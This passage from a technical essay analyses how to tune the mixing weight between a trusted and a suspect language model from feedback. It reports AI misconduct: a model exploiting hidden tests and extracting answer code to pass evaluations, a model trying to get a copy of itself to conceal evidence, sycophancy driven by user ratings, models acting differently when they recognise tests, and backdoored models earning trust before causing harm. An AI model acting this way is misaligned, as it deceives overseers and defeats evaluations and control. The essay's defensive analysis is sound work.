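| Mistral 7B, OpenChat 3.5 | GSM8K | 73.4 | 66.6 | 67.9 |

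With Llama and Qwen 2, equal weights scored 67.5 on MMLU and 83.1 on GSM8K, and learning the weights raised those scores by up to 1.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. On a different set of science questions, a controller trained on MMLU scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than one trained for that test.

The last row is the most relevant to a suspect–trusted pair because its two models differ greatly in ability. Mistral alone scored 56.5 on GSM8K. Both versions of the controller scored much lower than the 73.4 they would have reached by giving OpenChat all the weight. A strong suspect model and a small trusted one would usually differ by even more. Fu, Zhu and colleagues tested models of similar size and report that gains are smaller when the models' abilities are further apart.

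*Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tekin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RL-Focal, a system with two agents. One selects a few models from a pool, based on how often they have recently failed on the same questions. The other combines the selected models' answers. Both agents receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and a penalty of at least 1 for a wrong one. The selecting agent's penalty is larger if it used more models. With a pool of open models ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, RL-Focal scored 65.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 59.9% for the best single model, and 48.3% on GPQA, compared with 45.6% for the best single model.

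They also report that RL-Focal scored 69.2 on MMLU, which is below the 70.1 that RLAE scored with the same three models. They present this as a narrow win for RL-Focal because they compare it with 69.1, RLAE's score with two models. RL-Focal has a clearer advantage in cost. It ran the MMLU test for less than half as much because it didn't use every model on every question.

Both studies tuned the weights for accuracy and assumed that all the models could be trusted. Neither included a model that might recite a protected book or hide a backdoor. Both used benchmark scores as the reward instead of live ratings, and RLAE leaves human feedback to future work. These results show that a controller can learn useful weights from a rating of the combined answer, but they don't show that it would limit the harm from a suspect model.

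Tekin and colleagues did measure harm in one further test. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B, one each for helpfulness, safety and truthfulness, and had the selecting agent choose among them. A safety classifier flagged 33.3% of the resulting answers, compared with 35.6% for the safe model and 48.4% for the helpful one. They summarised each system by adding its helpfulness and truthfulness scores, subtracting the flagged percentage and dividing by three. The helpful model scored 25.3 and the truthful model 20.8, even though the classifier flagged only 5.2% of the truthful model's answers. An average like this lets a gain in helpfulness offset a large amount of harm.

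### Add a limit on harm

An operator who doesn't want that trade can look for the α with the best average rating among those whose harm rate stays below a limit h. A standard way to do this from feedback is to choose α to maximise

average rating − λ · (harm rate − h)

where λ is an adjustable penalty. After each answer, the program updates the penalty:

λ_new = max(0, λ + κ · (x − h))

Here x is 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and κ is a step size. If harm occurs more often than the limit allows, λ rises until the program selects a lower α.

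Suppose at most 1 answer in 10,000 may be harmful, and the program can use an α of 0.4 or 0.6. The higher weight improves the average rating by 0.02 but raises the harm rate from 0.5 to 5 in 10,000, so the program will choose 0.4 only when λ is above 0.02 / 0.00045, or about 44. With κ at 11, each harmful answer raises λ by 11, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.0011. If λ starts at zero, the program will use 0.6 for about 10,000 answers, about five of them harmful, before λ is large enough to make it switch to 0.4.

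Starting with a high penalty is safer. If λ starts at 100, the program will write about 100,000 answers with a weight of 0.4 before it tries 0.6. In the long run, though, λ settles near 44 whatever its starting value, and the program uses the higher weight for about 11% of answers. The average harm rate then rises to exactly the limit, because the rule rewards higher ratings but gives no reward for keeping harm below the limit.

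### Why the harm limit learns slowly

Nearly every answer can receive a useful rating, but harmful answers are rare. In the same example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 0.02 improvement would equal two standard errors after about 1,600 ratings, divided equally between the two weights. There is a 64% chance that none of those 1,600 answers would be harmful. The ratings could therefore provide good evidence that users prefer the higher weight before there is any sign of the extra harm.

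Even a run of thousands of harm-free answers can be too short to show that harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no harm in n answers is (1 − 0.0001)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. The operator therefore needs about that many harm-free answers to conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one of the answers is harmful, the number needed rises to about 47,000, and if two are, to about 63,000.

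The calculation assumes that somebody checks every answer. If users report a tenth of the harmful answers they receive, 30,000 answers without a report show only that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that α stays fixed, because answers generated with α = 0.4 can't show that α = 0.6 is safe. Finally, it assumes that the prompts are typical of future use, which won't be true if somebody later looks for prompts that extract a memorised text.

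One confirmed harmful answer is reason enough for an operator to lower α immediately, but an absence of reports can't justify raising it until tens of thousands of answers have passed.

### Drop the model that favoured the harmful answer

Reliable Consensus Sampling, from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, has a feedback version that assigns blame directly. Like the consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues, the basic method draws complete answers and accepts those to which enough models give high probability. Unlike theirs, it never abstains. If it rejects all R draws, it keeps the s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, where s is the number of models assumed safe. For each of these answers, it drops the s lowest model probabilities and adds up the rest, then returns the answer with the largest total.

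In the feedback version, the program records which model gave each returned answer the highest probability. If someone judges the answer unsafe, even much later, the program stops using that model for similar tasks, whether or not that model wrote the answer. In simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe.

The safety proof for the basic method has a problem with the number of rounds. It shows that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most

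R · μ + (1 − Z)^R

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and Z is the overlap between models, which is also the chance of accepting a draw. The paper wants to replace this with n · μ plus a negligible remainder, where n is the number of models. For the main term, R can't exceed n. For the remainder to be negligible, R has to be large. With an overlap of 0.11, as in the three-token example, reducing the remainder to one in a million takes 119 rounds, and so at least 119 models. The two demands are compatible only if the number of models grows with the number of rounds and the overlap doesn't shrink.

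The same derivation gives a bound of μ / Z plus the remainder for any number of rounds. This bound is useful only when the models overlap substantially, and they usually overlap very little on long answers.

With two models, the method offers no safety guarantee. The proof requires fewer than ⌈n/2⌉ unsafe models, so neither model in a pair can be unsafe. The paper's experiments set the assumed number of safe models to ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉, which is both models in a pair. Every draw is then accepted, so the result is an arithmetic mixture of whole answers, in which A has a probability of 0.455.

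The method works well in the three-token example if we instead assume one safe model. With ten rounds, it returns A 6.3% of the time, about the same as ordinary consensus sampling, and never abstains. But if the suspect model puts almost all its probability on A, the other answers have almost no chance of acceptance. A then has the highest acceptance probability among the rejected draws, so the method returns it 99.9% of the time. Ordinary consensus sampling would return A about 10% of the time and otherwise abstain or fall back on the trusted model.

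In the paper's own simulations, which used several models and 8,000 repetitions, avoiding abstention also had a drawback: the new method gave many more useful answers than consensus sampling, but about twice as many from unsafe models. When unsafe models were in the minority, 82.9% of the new method's answers came from safe models, compared with 20.4% for consensus sampling. Consensus sampling abstained 71.8% of the time, so 7.8% of its results came from unsafe models, compared with 17.1% for the new method. When the unsafe models colluded, those shares were 15.6% for consensus sampling and 32.1% for the new method.

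The feedback rule suits a pair of models better than the sampling method does. If the harmful answer is A, the suspect model gave it the higher probability, so the program drops that model and uses only the trusted one for similar tasks, which is the same as setting α to 0 for them. But if somebody judges B unsafe, the rule drops the trusted model and leaves only the suspect one. Operators who adopt the rule should therefore never let it remove the trusted model.

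### A router trained on user signals

OpenAI has used feedback to choose between models in a large commercial service. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the original GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sent each request to one of them. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

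Routing makes credit easier to assign because one model writes the whole response. If a user switches models and repeats the question, the service can compare both models on the same prompt. But these signals measure what users prefer and whether answers are correct. They can miss copying, because a user who is pleased with a passage copied from a novel has no reason to switch.

The router's history also suggests that learned choices can be hard to get right. When GPT-5 launched, developers complained of degraded performance, and many people blamed the router (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans and gave them the fast model by default (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). By August 2026, OpenAI had put fast and slow responses into a single model for Plus and Pro subscribers, who set the amount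 of thinking with a slider (ETV Bharat, *ChatGPT Removes Text Chat Limit For Free Users*, 2026).

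## Check whether the score can be gamed

A tuning rule raises α whenever the suspect model scores better, even if its answers are no better. The score may not measure harm. The suspect model may give good answers until α is high and then give harmful ones. The people or programs that assign the scores may also be mistaken, biased or dishonest.

### When the score leaves out the harm

Suppose the suspect model's loss is 0.1 lower than the trusted model's on ordinary prompts, but 1 in 10,000 of its answers is harmful. If nobody scores the harm, exponential weighting treats this model the same as a harmless one with the same advantage. With the earlier step size of 0.5, its weight α reaches 0.99 in 100 rounds, and there is a 99% chance that no harmful answer appears in those rounds.

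Now let the operator add a charge c to the model's loss for each harmful answer that reviewers detect, and let d be the share they detect. The average change in the log-odds of α per round is then

η · (0.1 − d · c / 10,000)

The weight falls in the long run only if d · c is above 1,000. If reviewers detect every harmful answer, the penalty for each one has to be more than 1,000 times the unit loss, the gap between the best and worst ordinary scores. If they detect a tenth, the penalty has to be more than 10,000 times the unit loss.

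A penalty equal to the harm may therefore be too small. Suppose a harmful answer does as much damage as 5,000 unit losses, and that this averages 0.5 per answer, five times the suspect model's advantage. If reviewers find only a tenth of the harmful answers and the operator applies a penalty of 5,000 for each one found, the average penalty is 0.05 and α still climbs towards 1. The operator should estimate the detection rate, for example by slipping known harmful answers into the review queue, and divide the penalty by it. Each type of harm needs its own estimate, because reviewers who catch 90% of copied passages may catch none of the security flaws in code.

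False alarms can also cancel the penalty, because harmless answers are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose a detector finds every harmful answer but also flags 1.00% of the suspect model's harmless drafts and 1.01% of the trusted model's. With a charge of 1,000 per flag, the trusted model is charged an average of 0.1 more per round for false alarms, which cancels the entire penalty for real harm.

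Even a correct penalty acts late, because the first harmful answer arrives after 10,000 rounds on average, and by then the log-odds have risen by about 500. A penalty of 1,000 lowers them by 500 in a single step. So α spends nearly all its time close to 0 or close to 1, and the first harmful answer will almost certainly come when the suspect model has nearly all the weight. The regret guarantee doesn't help either, because with losses of up to about 1,000, the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 per round only after about 35 million rounds. Protecting against rare, severe harms therefore requires a limit on α as well as a penalty.

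### When good answers earn weight for bad ones

A model can also perform well long enough to gain a high weight and then cause harm. This doesn't require intent, since a model with a planted backdoor answers normally until the trigger appears. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses the worst case, in which one source of advice is trying to do damage.

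In each round of their model, two experts predict a yes-or-no outcome. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The malicious expert knows the outcome and chooses whether to predict it correctly. The system averages the two predictions by weight, and its loss is the distance between that average and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Everyone then learns the outcome, and the system multiplies each wrong expert's weight by ε. This update is exponential weights with a step size of ln(1/ε).

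Suppose the trusted model is the honest expert, with accuracy μ = 0.9. Using it alone would give an average loss of 0.10. Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must fix its whole plan in advance, it can hardly cause more loss than it would by predicting wrongly every time. An expert that does this quickly loses its weight, and the average loss tends to 0.10.

A malicious expert that reacts to its current weight does more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, prove that the long-run average loss in this case is at most 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here. They also give a simple strategy that causes more loss than the baseline. Suppose the experts start with equal weights, and the system halves an expert's weight after each mistake and then rescales all the weights. The malicious expert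 predicts wrongly whenever its weight is 1/2 and correctly whenever its weight is 1/3.

| Malicious expert's weight | Its prediction | Honest expert's prediction | Loss | Malicious expert's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | wrong | right (90%) | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | wrong | wrong (10%) | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | right | right (90%) | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | right | wrong (10%) | 0.67 | 1/2 |

The malicious expert regains weight only when the honest one makes a mistake, so its weight is 1/2 in a tenth of the rounds and 1/3 in the rest. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.067, or 0.115.

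The damage depends on how sharply the system adjusts the weights. With the same strategy and equal starting weights, the average loss is 0.111 at a step size of 0.5 and 0.101 at a step size of 0.05. The average loss rises to 0.188, almost the maximum, if each mistake divides an expert's weight by 10,000 and the malicious expert starts with a weight of 0.99 and predicts wrongly only when it is at that weight.

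### A step size that shrinks

Bayraktar and colleagues therefore propose a step size that falls over time, η_t = √(8 · ln 2 / t). The safe way to use it is to compute the log-odds of the malicious expert's weight afresh in every round:

θ_t = η_t · (honest expert's total loss − malicious expert's total loss)

The system's total loss over N rounds then exceeds the honest expert's by at most 2 · √(N · ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8), whatever the malicious expert does. When μ is 0.9, the expected average loss is at most 0.112 over 10,000 rounds and 0.101 over a million, so it approaches the baseline of 0.10.

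The paper's update formula differs slightly from the version that uses total losses. It multiplies the current weight by exp(−η_t · loss) in each round, so early results permanently keep the large step sizes of the early rounds. The theorem that Bayraktar and colleagues cite covers only the total-loss version. Suppose the malicious expert predicts correctly for the first 8,100 of 10,000 rounds and wrongly for the last 1,900. Under the paper's formula, it gains weight at large step sizes and loses it at small ones, so it stays in control until almost the end, and the average loss is about 0.19. Under the total-loss version, it loses control after about 900 wrong predictions, and the average loss is about 0.10.

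Even in the second result, the system follows about 900 wrong predictions in a row, and the average is low only because the 8,100 rounds before them went so well. That may be acceptable for weather forecasts, but not when each wrong prediction stands for a leaked address or a security flaw. A shrinking step size also makes the system slower to react when a model's quality really changes, which is the problem that fixed share addresses.

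All these results assume that everyone learns the true outcome after every round. In the model above, the malicious expert loses weight after 90% of its wrong predictions and gains weight after 10% of its correct ones, so it needs nine correct predictions to make up for each wrong one. If checks catch only 1% of its wrong predictions but still count every correct one, a single correct prediction makes up for 11 wrong ones. If nobody ever finds the harm, the suspect model loses no weight, whatever the step size.

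Etesami and colleagues prove that a malicious expert that knows nothing about the outcomes can do no better against an arbitrary sequence than guess at random. A capable suspect model would know a lot about the outcomes, since it is often right where the trusted model is wrong.

### When honest raters reward the wrong thing

OpenAI encountered a misleading score when it updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user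 ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

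This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The update also retrained the model, whereas tuning α only moves the output between two existing models. But the same ratings would raise α if the suspect model were the more flattering one. The trial users would not have exposed the mistake, because they approved of the model out of the same preference that the ratings had rewarded. An operator who tunes α on ratings therefore needs at least one test that doesn't depend on whether users like the answer.

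Experiments support the claim that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described manipulation or deception. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A rule that tuned the weights from these ratings would have given more weight to the model that served people worse.

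Flattery is only one reason for misleading ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) lists three others. Users may rate an answer before its bad effects appear, they may not know everything the system did, and some may want to encourage harmful behaviour. The paper used simulated users and claims only that such feedback is realistic for a minority of people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a case from real chat logs in which a user praised a model for answering a jailbreak prompt. For a suspect–trusted pair, that praise would count as evidence for a higher α.

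A single α can also suit raters on average without suiting any particular one. OpenAI notes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't capture every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If most users want light conversation and a few ask about medicines, the ratings will mostly reflect the light conversation.

### When someone manipulates the ratings

A small group of attackers can reverse the comparison between two weights when honest users rate them almost equally. Suppose honest users rate answers written at α = 0.4 higher by 0.02 on average than answers written at α = 0.6. Attackers who can tell the two apart, perhaps by asking for a memorised passage, rate the 0.4 answers 0 and the 0.6 answers 1. The 0.6 answers then get the higher average once attackers supply more than about 2% of the ratings (0.02 / 1.02 ≈ 0.0196).

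One person may be able to game a system that trains a language model on feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only prompts and votes. The attacker asks for an output that the model sometimes produces by chance, upvotes it when it appears and downvotes the alternatives. After the developer trains on these votes, the change affects every user. Hillel and colleagues used the method to insert false facts and plausible but false financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

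Votes on α can't insert a new fact, because the mixture can only use what the two models already contain. This is an advantage of tuning one number instead of a whole model. But if the suspect model contains harmful material, an attacker only has to raise that model's weight, and the change affects every user who shares the setting.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, consider a stronger attacker who can alter any rating before it reaches the program. The attacker picks a target option, leaves its ratings alone and replaces every other option's rating with the worst possible one. The target then appears to be the best option, so any bandit algorithm whose average regret tends to zero, including EXP3, will choose it nearly every time.

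If there are three preset weights and the attacker's target, the suspect-heavy one, never has a loss above 0.3, each pick of another preset adds at least 0.7 to the program's regret on the altered ratings. The EXP3 bound for 100,000 answers is about 812, so the program picks the other presets at most 1,160 times on average. The attacker can therefore make the program pick the suspect-heavy preset almost 99% of the time by falsifying about 1.2% of the ratings.

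Ma and Zhou point out that a better learning algorithm lets the attacker falsify less, because it abandons the other options sooner. If the target sometimes gets the worst possible rating without interference, the attacker also has to raise some of the target's ratings. For EXP3, the total amount of falsification then grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T, which is still a shrinking share of all ratings. Few outsiders can alter every rating, but someone with access to the feedback database could, and so could a compromised grading program.

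### When the model exploits the scorer

A capable model may find ways to pass an automatically scored test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

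METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

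METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and says the wording of the tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says their agreement covered confidentiality but not the report's conclusions.

A tuning rule treats a success gained by cheating like any other unless someone detects it. If the suspect model solves as many coding tasks honestly as the trusted one but passes a further 10% by exploiting the tests, its loss is 0.1 lower, which is enough to push α towards 1. An operator can check for this by comparing the two models on a second set of tests that neither can read or alter. If most of the suspect model's lead disappears there, that lead came from exploiting the original tests.

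Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models often recognised when they were in an alignment test, and that this awareness reduced their covert misbehaviour. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but it warns that a future model with fewer visible problems might only have learned to hide them better.

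The earlier procedure for choosing a starting weight measures harm at several values of α. It is less reliable if the suspect model behaves well only in tests, because every value can then pass. Test prompts should therefore look like real traffic, and the operator should also check a random sample of real answers. Copying memorised passages is less of a worry here, since it doesn't depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

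### How over-optimisation came to light

Optimising hard against an imperfect score eventually makes the real result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

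They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning changes the model itself. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b as fitted constants, the large model's score followed

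best-of-n: D · (a − b · D)

reinforcement learning: D · (a − b · ln D)

The best-of-n curve peaks at D = a / 2b and returns to zero at D = a / b. D is the square root of the divergence, so the gain is gone once the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence at that curve's own peak.

More data and larger reward models reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, so an operator who trains one on a few hundred ratings may not get a useful one. A penalty on KL divergence made the large model's score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early.

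Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors in the score can't account for the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed, a higher score still means higher quality on average. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of score means an average of half a point more quality. True quality falls only when the errors are systematic or otherwise break these assumptions. So careless users slow the tuning of α, while users who consistently prefer flattery can move α in the wrong direction.

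*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits those results too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more answers. Its remedy is to subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each score, so that an unfamiliar answer isn't chosen because of a high but unreliable score.

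Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data can be trusted. In their model, the possible gain over the original language model is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the divergence budget, M is the number of comparisons, p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt, and σ is the spread in true quality. Once K passes the logarithm, extra divergence can't bring any further gain. With p at 1, that happens at 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and at 14.5 nats for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

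The limit doesn't apply directly to mixing, because it assumes that all the system's information about quality comes from the comparisons. When α rises, most of the benefit comes from what the suspect model learned in its own training.

### Does it apply when only one number changes?

Tuning α is a much weaker form of search than training a model. It only chooses among mixtures of two existing models, so it can't find a new way to game the score. Choosing the best of a few presets also inflates the winner's score only slightly by chance. If three presets are equally good and each has 500 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner's score is too high by 0.008 on average. With 20 presets, it is too high by 0.017.

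But changing a single setting can still move the output far from the trusted model. Gao and colleagues drew as many as 60,000 answers per prompt, which takes best-of-n to a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the original model. In the three-token example, the suspect model alone is 3.83 nats from the trusted one at a single token, so three such tokens add up to about 11.5 nats. Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimisation, but the comparison does show that having only one setting doesn't keep the output close to the trusted model.

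The results on over-optimisation apply almost directly if the trusted model is the reference model in Liu and colleagues' method and the suspect model is the preference-trained version of it. Raising α is then the same as optimising harder against the original reward model. The suspect model may already be past the point where further optimisation lowers actual quality, and users who share the reward model's biases will keep raising α anyway.

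For other pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities replaces the score, because raising α in a geometric mixture of whole answers always favours those with a higher log-ratio. Moderately high values probably come from knowledge that the trusted model lacks, and extremely high ones from memorised passages. Suppose the trusted model gives plain answers a probability of 0.9, informed answers 0.0999 and recited passages 0.0001, while the suspect model gives them 0.2, 0.79 and 0.01. Users rate them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, but the true value of a recited passage is −20 because reciting it harms its owner.

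| Suspect weight α | Share of recited passages | Average user rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 0.564 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.620 | 0.590 |
| 0.75 | 0.41% | 0.686 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.741 | 0.532 |

The true value peaks at an α of about 0.68, but the ratings keep rising until α reaches 1. A rule that follows the ratings would give all the weight to the suspect model and lose nearly all the gain from mixing.

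Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this situation for methods with one adjustable setting, such as the n in best-of-n. They claim that, under certain conditions on the method, the true result either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the score follows a normal distribution with mean θ, the setting, and standard deviation 1, and an answer with score x has true quality 1 + sin x. The average quality is then 1 + 0.61 · sin θ, which rises and falls repeatedly as θ increases. The claim does hold for the mixture above if true quality rises and then falls, once, as the log-ratio increases.

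An operator who can measure true quality can easily find a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues do this with a one-off sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. In one test, the two scores disagreed only on the top 5% of answers, yet choosing the best setting raised true quality by about 10% over plain best-of-n with around 50 answers. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong, and the same approach prevented the drop in true quality in every case where it would otherwise have occurred.

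For the whole-answer mixture, the slope of true quality with respect to α is the covariance between an answer's true quality and its log-ratio. An operator can estimate this slope by having experts judge a sample of answers at the current α, then lower α if the estimate is negative. This check can also miss rare harm. At α = 0.75 in the table, the true slope is already negative, but a random sample of 300 answers has a 29% chance of containing no recited passage, in which case the estimated slope would be positive. The sample should therefore include extra answers with very high log-ratios, weighted to match how often they really occur.

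## Put limits on the tuning, with a worked example

Ratings can keep pushing α up after the true value of the answers has started to fall, so an operator should set limits in advance on how far and how fast α may move. Each of these six limits depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Limit | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A ceiling on α | The tests behind it covered the harms that matter |
| Small steps | Somebody notices a problem before many steps have added up |
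| Quick decreases and slow increases | Reviewers find most harmful answers, and most confirmed reports are true |
| Separate signals for usefulness and harm | Every serious harm has its own measure |
| Audits on prompts the tuner never sees | The prompts resemble real use, and the suspect model doesn't recognise them as tests |
| A return to the starting weight when either model changes | The operator learns of the change |

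A step limit works better when it applies per week rather than per rating. If the log-odds of α can move by at most 0.2 a week, even many fake ratings can raise α only from 0.20 to 0.23 before somebody has a chance to look. The operator should also limit each account's share of the ratings, since Hillel and colleagues found that one ordinary user's votes can change a feedback-trained model for everybody.

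Quick decreases can come with a guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) analyses a rule that moves a setting a little after each correct prediction and much further back after each error. Applied to the suspect weight, it becomes

α_new = α + γ · (h − x)

where h is the tolerated harm rate, γ is the step size, and x is 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 otherwise. With h at 1 in 10,000 and γ at 0.1, one harmful answer lowers α by about 0.1, and it takes about 10,000 harmless ones to restore it.

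Suppose α starts at 0.2. It can't fall below −0.1, because at 0 or below the trusted model writes alone and, by assumption, causes no harm. The total fall is therefore at most 0.3, or three steps, plus whatever the harmless answers have added. That limits the number of harmful answers in T answers to h · T + 3, or 13 in 100,000, whatever order the prompts arrive in. But the bound covers only the harmful answers that reviewers find, and α keeps rising until they find one. Setting a maximum for α limits this rise without weakening the bound.

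The signals are separate because controlling one kind of error can leave another uncontrolled. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) tested this on a system that predicts a range for the depth of each point in an image. When the method controlled only the error over the whole image, there were 17% of time steps in which fewer than 60% of the points near the centre fell within their ranges. Controlling the error near the centre as well reduced that share to 9.9%. Similarly, in an average over all harms, a fall in copied code could hide a rise in leaked passwords.

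### Explore only while performance stays near a baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind its usual revenue. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, can also choose among preset weights. One preset is the baseline, with a known average rating μ₀, and the operator tolerates losing a share ρ of it. After t answers, the budget is

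(sum of the average ratings of the presets used) − (1 − ρ) · μ₀ · t

For each answer, the program takes these steps:

1. It calculates a plausible range for every preset's average rating.
2. It proposes the preset whose range has the highest top.
3. It recalculates the budget for that choice, counting every preset except the baseline at the bottom of its range.
4. It uses the proposed preset if the budget stays at or above zero, and the baseline otherwise.

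Suppose the baseline is α = 0.2, with an average rating of 0.70, and ρ is 5%. Every baseline answer adds 0.035 to the budget. An untried preset might have an average rating of zero, so its first trial could reduce the budget by 0.665, and the program has to use the baseline 19 times before that trial. Later trials use less of the budget as good ratings raise the bottom of the range.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the budget never goes below zero. Their method's regret grows roughly as √(n · K · L) + K · L / (ρ · μ₀), where n is the number of answers, K the number of alternatives to the baseline and L a logarithmic term. Keeping the budget from going below zero adds only the second term. A simpler plan, which uses the baseline until the budget can cover the worst case, multiplies the first term by about 1/(ρ · μ₀), or 29 in the example. They also prove that no algorithm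 can avoid added regret of about K / (ρ · μ₀) in the worst case. If an adversary chooses the ratings, their method's added regret rises to about K · L² / (ρ · μ₀)².

If the score is a user rating, this constraint protects the ratings of a suspect–trusted pair rather than its safety. Users will probably rate the higher weights above the baseline, so the budget will keep growing and the constraint will never restrain the suspect model. The operator could instead score each answer 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it isn't, but a ρ of 5% would then allow harm in about 5% of answers. Allowing only one extra harmful answer in 10,000 requires a ρ of 0.0001, and the program then needs 9,999 baseline answers before it can first try a new weight.

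The budget is also cumulative, so a model with a long harmless record can then copy a lot in a short time without exceeding it. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that earlier work on conservative exploration also uses cumulative constraints, and applies the constraint to each episode instead. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to have an expected reward close to the baseline's. A limit on each choice is better for preventing harm, since a person whose password leaks gains nothing from earlier harmless answers.

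Other work relaxes the assumptions about the baseline. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows the best choice to depend on the request and covers both known and unknown baseline rewards. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, observes that estimating the baseline and the new option separately can count the same uncertainty twice. In Cheng's experiments, estimating the difference between them directly led to far fewer returns to the baseline.

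*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the method to users who see two answers and pick the better one. Comparing the baseline with itself would give the program no information, so when the budget runs out, the program pairs the baseline with an informative alternative. The constraint counts only the better answer of each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is acceptable. Because the user sees both answers, this is reasonable when the worse one is dull but not when it is harmful.

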